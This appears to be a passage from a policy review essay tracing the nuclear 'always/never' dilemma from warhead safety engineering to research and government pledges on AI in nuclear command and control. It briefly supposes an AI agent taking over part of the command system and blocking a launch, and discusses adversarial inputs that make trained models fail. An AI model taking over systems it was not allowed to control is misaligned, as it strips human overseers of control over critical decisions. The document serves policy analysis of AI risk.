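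Making warheads safer could also add weight. Some modern explosives are very hard to set off by accident, but they are heavier and bulkier than older ones. Safety experts wanted to use one in the W-88 warhead for the Trident submarine missile. According to Burr, the Navy overruled them because the extra weight would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. According to the handbook, every American warhead meets the safety criteria, including those without all the available safety features. Officials therefore still had to decide whether to make a warhead safer than the criteria required.

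### A number for carrying out orders

The armed forces also try to measure "always". In June 2020, Strategic Command issued an instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems and reporting the results. The instruction defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that, within the system's time limit, crews receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit a weapon. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a partly censored copy, which Hayes analysed in March 2026.

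The measurement starts when the message is sent and ends when the weapon is released, so it covers decoding, authentication and any coded locks. If feasible, every flight test should start with an exercise order and run through the whole sequence. Otherwise the services may test the stages separately. Twice a year the Air Force also rehearses launching its land-based missiles, with crews turning the keys and the process stopping just before ignition. Separate radio tests check whether an airborne command post can reach the launch sites. A connection rate of 99% is rated green, and anything below 96% is rated red.

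Each service chooses its own method of calculation, subject to Strategic Command's approval, so the results may not be comparable. The actual reliability figures are secret. Planners also leave them out of their main estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target, which multiplies four probabilities:

P(arrival) = P(weapon survives until launch) × P(weapon works) × P(weapon penetrates defences) × P(weapon clears terrain)

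The formula assumes that the crew has received a valid order and obeyed it. Hayes considers this a serious gap and fears that precise-looking figures could give commanders and presidents false confidence and make them more willing to use the weapons. The gap is clear from the instruction, but the effect on presidents is conjecture, since Hayes gives no example of one who relied on such figures.

He also draws on Ashton Carter's 1987 argument that nobody could give a single meaningful probability of messages getting through during a nuclear war. Aircraft would fly out of range, batteries would run down and explosions would disturb the atmosphere, so the probability would keep changing. Operators would also improvise, and rehearsing that realistically would mean letting them depart from the procedures that prevent unauthorised launches. The "always" demand includes retaliation after a surprise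 attack, but the tests mostly measure the easier case of an intact system in peacetime.

### Unauthorised use has no published equivalent

Strategic Command's instruction, as Hayes describes it, has no equivalent measure for "never", such as the probability that someone launches or arms a weapon without a valid order. The handbook sets precise numerical limits for accidents but none for unauthorised use. It describes use control, the prevention of deliberate unauthorised use, in terms of devices and procedures such as coded locks. A separate Department of Defense manual states that safety measures cannot give "absolute assurance" against an unauthorised act, only "acceptable assurance".

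Use control has no public counterpart to the one-in-a-million rule, though secret estimates may exist. Stevens lists Army studies from 1984–85 of deliberate unauthorised launches, and Donnell mentions specific requirements for use control without giving figures.

Some parts of the problem are easy to quantify, such as the chance of guessing a lock's code. Schlosser reports that a modern coded lock has a six-digit code, with a million possible combinations, and disables the weapon after repeated wrong entries. If the lock allowed ten different guesses, someone guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000. Those odds don't apply to someone who knows the code or can bypass the lock. Schlosser adds that a skilled technician could have opened a stolen weapon fitted with an early lock and bypassed the lock within a few hours.

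According to Blair, a worse outcome was once possible, because two members of a Minuteman crew could have composed a complete, authentic-looking launch order that could then have gone out to all the strategic missile forces. Strong links and weak links would have made no difference, since other crews who obeyed the order would have been following their procedures correctly and the weapons would have received the right signals.

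### What tests can show

Tests are good at finding common failures. If every test is an independent trial under realistic conditions and none fails, about 300 tests are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a feasible number for a radio link. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests, and one in a billion would take about three billion.

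Even the smaller of those two programmes is impractical when the tests destroy the weapons. Donnell adds that engineers lack facilities to reproduce some of the required conditions, and that accidents vary too much for any number of tests to cover them. Engineers therefore base the case for safety on parts whose behaviour they can predict, such as a material that melts at a known temperature, and then combine those parts. If each of two independent safety subsystems fails once in 1,000 accidents, both fail together once in a million accidents.

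That multiplication is valid only if the two subsystems fail independently. Suppose one in every hundred failures of the first subsystem has a cause that also disables the second, such as a shared manufacturing fault. Both would then fail in about 11 of every million accidents, eleven times the permitted rate. Testing each subsystem alone could easily miss the connection. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

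People are even harder to test. A drill shows whether a crew can follow the procedure for an exercise message, but not whether they would obey a real order to kill millions of people. A crew member who might one day fire without an order could also have a perfect training record. US forces screen people for emotional problems and drug abuse and require them to work in pairs. These precautions probably reduce the risk, but nobody can run enough realistic trials of a rare act of disobedience to say by how much. The risk may also change in a crisis, when orders are confused and crews are frightened.

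Organisations can distort the results too. According to Schlosser, the Air Force disclosed in January 2014 that 34 launch officers at a Montana base had lost their certification for cheating on proficiency exams. Another launch officer had told RAND Corporation researchers, "We just don't want to get in trouble." The cheating makes the 34 officers' exam scores poor evidence that they would have succeeded in a real launch, though it does not prove they would have failed. It also fits Sagan's view that units protect their own interests in what they report.

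### A specification and a conflict

Sandia's engineers generally treat "always" and "never" as a specification. Sandia Lab News' *Always/Never documentary tells story of nuclear weapon safety, security* (2015) quotes a laboratory executive on their commitment to the "Always/Never paradigm". Sandia National Laboratories' later press release, *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence*, calls the two demands "principles" that apply across a whole weapon system. Feaver and Sagan treated the demands as a conflict that political leaders and military organisations had to manage.

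Weaver falls between the two groups. He cites Feaver and acknowledges that a safety device can stop a weapon from working, but he describes the conflict as one between a device's safety and its reliability, and leaves out civilian control. Reliability engineers who write about AI also use the phrase in its engineering sense.

Under the specification, strong links and weak links made accidental detonation much less likely without making the weapons useless. But engineering alone could not determine how much risk was acceptable, or whether a safer explosive was worth a shorter range. Officials chose the limits, and the services argued over what to give up for more safety. The numbers therefore partly reflect how people settled the conflict at a particular time.

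Weaver suggests applying the approach to command and control by adding features that fail safe without blocking genuine messages. But a command network, unlike a weapon, has no obvious safe state. If a fire ruins one warhead out of thousands, deterrence hardly suffers. If an attack silences the command network, failing safe blocks false orders but also prevents the retaliation on which deterrence depends.

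## Research on cyberattack and automation that brought the phrase to AI

As armed forces moved nuclear command onto digital equipment, it became vulnerable to cyberattack, and software could take over more of the work. Several scholars, including Feaver, used the always/never dilemma to think about these changes, and their work brought the phrase from the history of nuclear weapons into research on AI.

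### Advance authority to fight hackers

Feaver and Geers published their chapter in 2014 and a revised version in 2017. They asked whether political leaders should let cyber commanders act without asking first, as presidents had once let generals use nuclear weapons. Three features of nuclear war had led presidents to predelegate this authority: an attack could be quick, it could be a surprise, and only specialists understood the weapons.

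Cyberattacks share three features with nuclear war. Malicious code can cross a network almost instantly. The most advanced attacks exploit a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so nobody can list in advance what defenders should respond to. Few politicians understand the technology well enough to direct a response in detail. Feaver and Geers therefore thought that delegating some authority before an attack might be inevitable. That authority would have to reach lower ranks than nuclear authority did, with looser conditions.

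Generals with nuclear authority would probably have had some warning and a little time to think. A cyberattack may do its damage before an officer looks at the evidence, so the authority to respond might have to go to a machine instead of a commander. Critics of nuclear predelegation had feared that kind of automatic response. Feaver and Geers considered some automation unavoidable in network defence and saw little difficulty in authorising it as long as the software only defends. An aggressive counterattack would still need human planning.

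Yet they denied that cyberattacks pose the always/never dilemma. They first wrote that it would not apply "quite like" it does to nuclear weapons, but later dropped the qualification. They reasoned that cyberattacks do less harm than nuclear attacks. Hackers attack American networks almost constantly, and the country tolerates this. The effects often fade, and defenders can sometimes reverse them. A government that responds too slowly to a cyberattack will normally survive, so it has much less reason to accept the risks of predelegation.

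Cyberattacks are also harder to trace than ballistic missiles, which, as Feaver and Geers put it, "have a return address". In 2008 the US military found malicious code on Central Command's networks, including classified ones. It had arrived on a USB drive that someone plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps a Russian one, but could not be sure. They could still ban flash drives throughout the armed forces without knowing who was responsible. Feaver and Geers therefore advised that commanders should be free to block an attack at once, whoever is behind it, but should have to identify the attacker before any significant retaliation. In the worst cases, commanders might disable the attacking computer, although it could also be serving a hospital.

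The chapter is inconsistent about how fast cyberattacks move. It describes them as moving at close to the speed of light when it makes the case for predelegation, but in the case against, it says they usually move "at human speed", through many steps that defenders can notice. Both can be true, because an attacker may prepare for months and then do the damage in seconds. In that case, the argument for automatic authority applies only to those last seconds, and better monitoring during the preparation might make such authority less necessary.

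Civilian control carries over to cyber operations better than Feaver's other two demands. Cyber forces fight on the same networks that people use for banking and email, so Feaver and Geers expected politicians to insist on "positive control", meaning that civilians must authorise the action, even though the stakes were lower than with nuclear weapons. They also kept the possibility, from the nuclear case, that an enemy cuts the lines of command. They treated the military as having interests of its own, since officers may want to fire to save their forces when civilians would accept the loss.

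### Attacks on the command network

Feaver and Geers compared cyber operations with nuclear weapons. In June 2019 Lindsay, a political scientist, asked what would happen if a state used cyber operations against nuclear weapons. He treats the two demands as "always-never" criteria that a command network has to meet, with an "inherent tension" between them. A hacker could make the network fail either one. Disconnecting sensors or blocking messages might prevent a lawful retaliation, while forged credentials or a mistake during the intrusion might cause a launch that nobody had ordered.

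Lindsay illustrated the tension with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviets have built a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks them. The Americans have delegated so much authority that a deranged general can send bombers to Russia on his own. Both arrangements serve "always", but together they cause a catastrophic failure of "never". Lindsay compared the general to a hacker because he tricks loyal airmen into starting a war that their government does not want.

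The standard defence against hacking is redundancy. Spare sensors and links help operators notice and correct false data, and a mixture of different equipment prevents one flaw from exposing the whole system. But spares cost money, operators have to process the extra data, and mixed equipment is hard to connect. Lindsay saw the always/never trade-off here too. That stretches the idea a little, because complexity that overloads operators may make a network worse at meeting both demands, rather than better at one and worse at the other.

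Lindsay's more original point is that a government may go into a crisis believing that it can retaliate when it cannot. Hackers who have disabled its nuclear command network have to keep quiet, because the government would repair the damage if it found out. The attacker has become stronger but cannot prove it without losing the advantage, which Lindsay calls the "cyber commitment problem."

An invented example shows why that is dangerous. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them. The stronger state expects an even chance of winning a war, with losses of 40 from the fighting, so war is worth 10 to it (0.5 × 100 − 40) and it would accept any settlement worth more than that. It then secretly disables its rival's command network. It now expects a 90% chance of winning, with losses of 5, so war is worth 85. The rival doesn't know about the attack and offers a settlement worth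 30, which it thinks is generous. The stronger state rejects the offer but can't explain why without revealing what it did.

Lindsay listed 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and considered this one the most dangerous, because it could tempt even leaders who were thinking clearly. Most of the others require panic, misjudgement or a malfunction. He thought the risk was greatest where a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a skilled attacker, as when North Korea faces the United States.

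Lindsay also stressed that all 21 were very unlikely, though his plausibility ratings are his own judgments, not measured probabilities. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, took years of preparation, and an operational nuclear force should be a harder target. There is better evidence that governments want this ability than that they have it. In the Cold War, for instance, a secret American programme called Canopy Wing aimed to disrupt Soviet command, and the Warsaw Pact learned of it through spies.

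Lindsay kept both the "always" and "never" demands and the conflict between them, but focused on an enemy who attacks the command system. He attributed the danger more to human organisations than to the age of their computers. He reduced civilian control to the phrase "legitimate authority" and a remark that an unauthorised launch could follow a breakdown between civilians and the military.

### The two demands as a computer security policy

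Avin and Amadae (2019) restated "always" and "never" in computer security terms in their chapter *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published the chapter in May 2019 in the collection *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk*.

A security policy is a set of rules about who may do what with a computer system. The "trusted computing base" is everything in the system that has to work properly for those rules to hold. Avin and Amadae took the term from a 1985 US Department of Defense standard. Suppose an office allows its staff to read only their own files. The software that checks permissions is part of the trusted computing base, because a fault in it could let people read each other's files. A well-designed system keeps the calculator out of the trusted computing base, so that a fault in the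 calculator cannot break the rule. Engineers try to keep the trusted part small so that they can examine all of it.

Avin and Amadae proposed a policy for nuclear deterrence with three requirements. Authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response, they must always be able to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. The trusted computing base then includes every command, communications, intelligence and warning system whose failure would undermine any of these requirements.

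With this version, engineers can ask which of the three rules would fail if an enemy controlled a given component. The answers show how large the trusted part really is. Some satellites, for example, serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They get less security scrutiny than purely nuclear systems, and an enemy might attack one in a conventional war without realising that the victim would see this as an attack on its nuclear forces. The policy also explicitly includes detection in "always", while most definitions leave it out.

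But the three rules leave out the conflict between "always" and "never". They read like requirements that a good enough system could satisfy together, and nothing in them implies that making a launch easier for authorised people could also make it easier for everyone else. The rules also leave out accidents, since a bomb that explodes in a fire breaks none of them. Nor does a launch in response to a false alarm, provided that authorised people carry it out, because rule (a) requires the system to detect real attacks but not to reject false ones. "Authorised personnel" could also mean generals as well as elected leaders. However, Avin and Amadae wanted to identify what needed protecting, and they offered the policy as something that deterrence "presumably" requires.

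The familiar label does appear later in the chapter, as the "always/never alert status" on which deterrence relies. There, "never" means "never subject to compromise", which is broader than preventing unauthorised use. A hacker who silently blocked a lawful launch would violate this requirement, although under the usual definitions that is a failure of "always".

Avin and Amadae used this framework to argue against machine learning in nuclear systems. It is harder to inspect what a model has learned than to inspect ordinary code. An attacker can also craft an input that reliably makes a trained model go wrong, and in 2019 there was no robust defence. A standard precaution is to reduce the number of points where attackers can reach a system, for instance by disconnecting it from networks. Autonomous systems tend to need more connections and functions, which conflicts with this precaution.

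Machine learning can also help the attacker, even if the defender doesn't use it. The attacker could use it to find out from procurement records what equipment a rival has installed, and then to search that equipment's software for flaws. The attacker could also use it to tailor messages to voters, officials and possible recruits, in order to reduce a nuclear force's funding and staff. Such an influence campaign would weaken "always" without anyone breaking into a military computer. These methods already existed in 2019, but Avin and Amadae expected automation to make them cheaper and harder to trace, and therefore more tempting.

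They advised nuclear states to keep machine learning and autonomy out of nuclear command and the intelligence systems that directly support it, because adding the technology would inevitably create new vulnerabilities. They did allow machine learning for some monitoring, such as checks on suppliers. New vulnerabilities are a real drawback, but the argument does not show that they outweigh the benefits, since a new system might remove more weaknesses than it adds. They recommended weighing drawbacks against benefits for conventional intelligence systems, but recommended a ban for nuclear ones without doing so. The best defence of that choice is that a single failure could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability well.

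Avin and Amadae were more persuasive about attacks on other countries' systems. The United States could suffer most if a fault or a hacker caused the Russian command system to malfunction, so it benefits when Russian systems are secure. An intrusion meant to weaken a rival's "always" could also damage its "never". They therefore wanted nuclear states to leave each other's command systems alone and share defensive techniques.

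### Why a military might accept risky automation

Paul Scharre (2016), an analyst at a Washington think tank, examined conventional weapons that would choose their own targets in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He wrote that forces must be ready to respond at a moment's notice, but not so ready that they set off a crisis. This problem is similar to the "always/never" dilemma, although he did not use that phrase. He cited Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* and relied heavily on Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

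Scharre was particularly worried that identical machines could all fail together. A thousand soldiers will rarely all make the same mistake, but a software flaw in one weapon is in every copy of it. A person who approves each attack can stop after the first mistake.

Three years later, he and two co-authors used the phrase in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) to explain why safety is harder for armed forces than for airlines or power stations. Everyone who runs an airliner wants it to be safe, but a military also has to be effective against an enemy and may have to give up some safety to achieve that. The three wrote that the "always-never dilemma" captures this balance for nuclear forces, and they quoted Sagan's judgment that meeting both demands is "impossible".

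Their paper applied the dilemma to automation broadly, not only to machine learning. Most of the automation it covers is older than modern AI and follows "if-then" rules that experts wrote, like an airliner's autopilot. They considered machine learning too easy to fool for nuclear operations and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late. They did not oppose automation in general, which they thought could filter false alarms and give leaders more time.

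Their main claim is that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will accept riskier automation. A country with submarines hidden at sea can miss the first signs of an attack and still retaliate later, while a country that could lose its whole arsenal in the first strike might not be able to.

A simple calculation, again with invented figures, shows the logic. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, M the cost of failing to respond to a real attack, and F the cost of responding to a false one. Responding has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or in other words when

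p > F / (F + M)

If missing an attack would be a quarter as bad as a mistaken response, the state should wait until it is 80% sure of an attack before responding. If missing an attack would be four times as bad, 20% is enough. Even with equally good sensors, the vulnerable state has more reason to build a system that reacts quickly to doubtful evidence.

Horowitz and colleagues gave several supporting examples. According to research they cited, Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack than about false alarms, and China has invested in AI to help commanders detect such an attack sooner. Russia has developed an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, which Vladimir Putin presented as an answer to American missile defences. By contrast, the general in charge of the US bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

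These cases illustrate the claim but do not test it, and the authors said only that insecure states "may" behave this way. The United States has also automated parts of its network. From 1968 a computer system could send launch orders to the forces, and once someone had started a transmission, it could continue even if an attack destroyed the command centres. American planners may have felt insecure at the time, but if every state that automates counts as insecure, no evidence could refute the claim. A proper test would have to measure how vulnerable each arsenal was before looking at what its owners automated.

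Horowitz and colleagues suggested that fear of a coup, as well as fear of a foreign attack, might lead a government to automate its nuclear forces, so that a few trusted people could run them. This is close to Feaver's assertive control, except that software replaces the officers the leader distrusts. It is also the closest the paper comes to Feaver's third demand, though the leader need not be an elected civilian. The paper also uses "positive human control" to mean keeping a person in charge of the weapon, which mostly serves the "never" side of the dilemma.

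### Perimeter

The Soviet system Perimeter, which Lewis and Tertrais spell Perimetr, is a striking example of a state automating because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. Accounts differ, but Horowitz and colleagues pieced together the main steps from interviews with former Soviet officers and other reports. Someone would switch the system on in a crisis. Light, radiation, pressure and seismic sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

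Perimeter worked like predelegation, except that sensors detected whether the conditions had been met. A handful of officers outside the normal chain of command made the final decision. It is uncertain how far the Soviet Union took the idea. Some former officials said a dead hand never entered service, while others said the system was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic.

Perimeter's purpose complicates the claim about risky automation. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about the system, so it could hardly have deterred an American attack. Former officers said it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. On that account, a machine built for "always" also made a mistaken war less likely. But it also created a new danger, because an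 accidental explosion at home during a communications failure could have left the launch decision to the officers in the bunker. The public evidence does not show which effect was larger. A frightened state may therefore choose more automation without necessarily raising the overall risk.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded, and a large red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought the chances that it was real were about even, but he reported a malfunction because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense. The warning was a false alarm caused by sunlight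 reflecting off clouds.

Scharre used the incident in 2016 to show the value of a human who can draw on the wider context. He was careful about what might have happened if Petrov had decided differently. Relations between the superpowers were very tense, but Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody knows how his superiors would have responded to a report of an attack.

The 2019 paper used the Petrov case to discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Petrov resisted this bias, but the paper suggested that the display made doing so harder than necessary, because the satellites had detected a flash and the words "missile strike" were an interpretation. A screen that showed only a flash would have left the interpretation to Petrov, but it would have added a step when time was short.

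Petrov's decision protected "never", but by his own estimate there was an even chance that the attack he reported as a malfunction was real. A warning officer who often dismissed real attacks would seriously undermine "always". The case is therefore good evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, but not of how often people will.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements. In the first shootdown, the computer mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile, and the electronic system that should have identified it as friendly failed. The shot required the operator's approval, and the operator gave it. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and colleagues wrote that humans kept the final decision in both cases, but Scharre's more detailed 2016 account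 supports this only for the first. In the second, the operator made the battery ready while it was in automatic mode, apparently without realising that it would then fire by itself.

The KGB developed another computer program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what their leaders already believed about American intentions, and the program's results then reinforced the leaders' fears. Many of those leaders had engineering backgrounds, which may have led them to give the numbers extra weight. This is the problem of self-interested reporting that Sagan described, except that the reports passed through a computer. Modern software would not necessarily solve it. No one has data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test a warning system on, and after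 years of good performance in peacetime, leaders could come to trust the system in a crisis even though it had never been used in one.

### Following the citations

Feaver and Geers cited Feaver's own *Guarding the Guardians* for the trilemma. Horowitz and colleagues cited page 278 of Sagan's book for the dilemma, so their readers would find Feaver only by looking up Sagan. For his "always-never" passage, Lindsay cited Bracken and an essay by Christopher Ford on giving leaders more time to decide. None of his 43 notes mentions Feaver, although he cited Sagan and Schlosser on nuclear accidents. Avin and Amadae cited neither Feaver nor Sagan.

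The reference to Sagan gives a page and repeats his word "impossible", which is strong evidence that the three authors knew his book and thought it supported their point. It does not show where they first came across the phrase. Scharre had already cited the same book in 2016 without using the phrase, though he was writing mainly about conventional weapons and had less need for it. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, because the phrase was common among nuclear specialists by 2019 and writers seldom credit a stock phrase.

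Avin and Amadae thanked Lindsay for "unpublished materials and insights" and cited two of his published papers on cybersecurity. His own paper using the phrase came out a month after their chapter, so they may well have read a draft and taken the phrase from it. But they did not say what the materials contained, and their policy includes a rule about detecting threats, while his criteria have no such rule. They could also have got the phrase from Schlosser's book or from the Cambridge workshop on nuclear weapons and computers whose participants they thanked.

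Publication dates are a poor guide to who influenced whom. Horowitz and colleagues discussed an early draft at a workshop in January 2018, nearly two years before the final version, so the papers that appeared earlier in 2019 may not have influenced theirs.

The dilemma reached AI researchers through Sagan, which may have affected what they took from it, since he wrote about accidents and Feaver wrote about civilian control. Scharre had already used Sagan's book as a source when he returned to the dilemma in a later interview about AI. His work with Horowitz and Velez-Green contains much about accidents and little about civilian control. But a simpler explanation is that all three were writing about machines and considered civilian control a separate subject.

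## Policy reports, law and testimony on AI in nuclear command since 2020

The 2019 papers gave writers on AI a name for the conflict between readiness and restraint, but it has not become standard in policy reports. Of five reports and articles on AI in nuclear command from 2021 to 2026, only one relies on the name, and it keeps less of the original dilemma than two others that describe the conflict in other terms.

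Hruby and Miller's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, went through the possible uses of AI one by one. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offered governments five principles for deciding where AI belongs. Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) was a primer on existing systems for a workshop at the Institute for Security and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) came out of a one-day workshop in Washington for 30 officials and specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz asked when AI would make nuclear war more likely.

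The table compares them with the five elements of the original dilemma.

| Text | Wording | Credit | Elements that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hruby and Miller | Certain retaliation weighed against launch by machine error | None | Both demands; the conflict; an enemy who attacks the command system |
| Federation of American Scientists | "Always/Never" mission, challenge and capabilities | None | Both demands, though the definition covers only "never"; civilian authority; an enemy who attacks the command system; traces of organisational interests |
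| Lin | A chain of command that delivers authorised orders and prevents other launches | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Both demands; the conflict, but only over launch on warning; an enemy who attacks the command system |
| Mishra and Reiner | No such phrase in the account of US policy and existing systems | None | Presidential authority, in a quoted pledge |
| Horowitz | Confidence in retaliation weighed against risky automation | Sagan, for accidents | All except civilian authority |

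Jill Hruby and Michael Horowitz more likely left out the phrase because they organised their work around another idea, strategic stability, than because they did not know it. Strategic stability means roughly that neither of two rivals feels pressed to strike first. Both writers had reason to know the phrase. Hruby spent 34 years at Sandia and directed it from 2015 to 2017, after the laboratory had finished its documentary *Always/Never*. Horowitz was lead author of the 2019 paper that explained the "always-never dilemma", and he cites that paper repeatedly.

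The two ideas overlap but can lead to different conclusions. The always/never dilemma concerns one country's control of its own weapons, while strategic stability concerns how countries react to each other. Hruby and Miller give the example of American sensors that could use AI to track Russia's new hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and show up late on ground radar. Earlier warning would help the United States meet both demands of the dilemma. But Russia would see the sensors as a step towards shooting its missiles down and might build new weapons in response, a risk that looking only at the American arsenal would not reveal.

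### A mission, a challenge and a capability

Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson wrote the chapter of the Federation of American Scientists report that contains the phrase. They define nuclear command as ensuring that the weapons will be used only at the president's direction and never without proper authority. Both halves of this definition mean almost the same thing and belong to the "never" demand. Wolfsthal and Stephenson return to the "always" demand a few lines later, when they mention the president's need for reliable contact with the forces and quote the Department of Defense handbook on the need to "ensure the authorized employment" of the weapons.

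Wolfsthal and Stephenson call the two demands first a "mission", then a "challenge" and finally a set of "capabilities". They write that some uses of AI carry "little or no risk to the always/never challenge" and could make accidental or unauthorised use less likely. (The printed text has "authorized use", presumably a slip.) Later they note that the people who protect these capabilities see substantial advantages in AI. They never say that serving one demand may harm the other. Their version is close to Sandia's, in which "always" and "never" are two requirements in a specification. They weigh the benefit of each use of AI against its risk, rather than weighing the two demands against each other.

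The workshop's participants did raise problems that fit the older dilemma. Many hoped that AI would give a president more time to decide, but some feared that rapid machine analysis would push leaders to decide sooner. Participants also raised the possibility that an AI agent might take over part of the system and prevent a launch. That would be a failure of "always", which writers on AI and nuclear weapons seldom consider because they usually worry about an unwanted launch.

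The Federation of American Scientists report also discusses civilian control in more depth than the other four texts. Wolfsthal asks how a president should weigh options from a very capable AI system against those from senior military and civilian advisers. Congress often confirms or promotes these advisers, which makes them part of the country's checks and balances in a way that software is not. Feaver worried that officers might make decisions that belonged to civilians. In Wolfsthal's scenario the president would still decide, but with advice from a system that is not accountable to anyone.

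### The conflict without its name

Hruby and Miller describe a problem much closer to Feaver's dilemma. They consider automated retaliation risky because a machine error could launch the weapons. They also call it potentially stabilising, since an enemy has less reason to attack if retaliation is swift and certain. Both effects come from taking people out of the decision. They add that American decision-makers have concluded that the danger of an accidental nuclear war outweighs the benefit.

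They give three reasons why some states might still want such a system. The leader might die or lose contact before ordering retaliation. The weapons might not survive a first strike unless they were launched quickly. War might have become too fast for people to manage. This last argument comes from two military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who proposed an American AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" using responses chosen in advance.

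Lin, by contrast, writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" for entrusting a computer with the decision to launch. He may not consider the Lowther and McGiffin proposal serious. Or he may think that whoever chose the responses in advance has made the decision, but by that reasoning almost any automatic system, including Perimeter, would count as under human control.

Retired Admiral James Winnefeld has proposed a way to ease the conflict without choosing a side. A president who receives warning of an attack would decide, while the missiles are thought to be in flight, what the forces should do if nuclear explosions follow and the president dies. Nothing would launch until several explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. A false alarm alone could not start a war, and killing the president would not prevent retaliation. The drawback is that only weapons and communications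 that survive the attack could be used after the wait, which favours submarines over missiles in silos. Explosions are also imperfect evidence of who attacked, or whether anyone did. The risk researcher Anthony Barrett has suggested that Perimeter's sensors could mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack.

Hruby and Miller also find the conflict in early warning, where AI looks more useful and less frightening. A program that tracks a hypersonic missile for longer can predict its target more accurately, but this leaves less time to respond. Software could also issue a warning as soon as a satellite detected a launch from a site where the software had already detected preparations, before radar confirmed it. Leaders would gain some minutes but would have to begin deliberating without the protection of a second kind of sensor.

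Horowitz keeps the 2019 paper's claim that insecure states accept riskier automation, and adds a theory of how trust in a technology changes. At first, people expect too much of the machine and accept its mistakes. After accidents, they trust it too little, even as it improves, and ignore warnings or corrections that would have helped them. With more experience, their expectations match what the machine can do. Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. The sequence is plausible, but he calls it notional and says there is too little evidence about AI in nuclear forces to test it.

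He has softened one part of the earlier argument. In 2019 he and his co-authors stressed that a military, unlike an airline, may give up some safety to be effective against an enemy. In 2026, setting out the case that the dangers are exaggerated, he points out that "militaries want their systems to work" and that a system with serious safety flaws does not work well. This is true of a warning program that gives a false alarm every week. It is less true of a launch system that always works in a real attack but launches by mistake once in 30 years, because a frightened government might think that such a system worked very well.

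The conflict also affects diplomacy. Horowitz suggests that countries could agree to keep "positive human control" over launch decisions, meaning that a person must always take part. But he expects the states least confident in their ability to retaliate to be the least willing to sign. Those states also have the strongest reason to automate, so the agreement would mostly bind countries that had little interest in removing people from launch decisions.

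### What governments have promised

The best-known American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Defense Department statement of nuclear policy. It promised that a person would stay "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the usual terminology, a person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens. A person "on the loop" supervises, and can override, a system that acts by itself.

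France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint paper in July 2022. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast called their statement a rare case of something that looks like international regulation of AI, and said that, as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not withdrawn from it. Russia has made no such commitment, although the Federation of American Scientists report mentions signs that Russian officials think similarly.

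Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three ways this could happen: AI could affect how weapons function, affect the checks that confirm a message came from the command authorities, or weaken the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions.

Most of these commitments express only the "never" demand. They limit what may happen without a person's approval, but none promises retaliation if no suitable person is alive to approve it. The pledges were meant to reassure other countries and a public worried about machines, and governments elsewhere often affirm the "always" side, their ability to retaliate. Lin cites the same 2022 review for both demands, as duties of the chain of command.

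Section 1638 is a partial exception. Congress named both the functioning of weapons and the checking of orders, so the wording can cover failures of "always" as well as "never". A weapon that doesn't work when a president properly orders its use is a failure of "always", and so is a check that rejects a genuine order. The word "safeguards" suggests, however, that Congress was thinking mainly of misuse.

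The statute is also narrower because it requires human action only in the "execution" of the president's decisions, not in the information and advice that led to them. The 2022 review covers "informing" the president as well, while the Biden–Xi statement concerns only the decision itself. A country could therefore let AI assess the warning, recommend a target and draft the order without clearly departing from what Biden and Xi said, so long as a person made the final choice.

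Human control need not be civilian control, since a general with predelegated authority is also a human in the loop. The American texts refer to the president's decisions, and Britain has promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times, which comes closest to Feaver's third demand. But the Biden–Xi wording requires only that a human make the decision, so it would permit any officer to do so.

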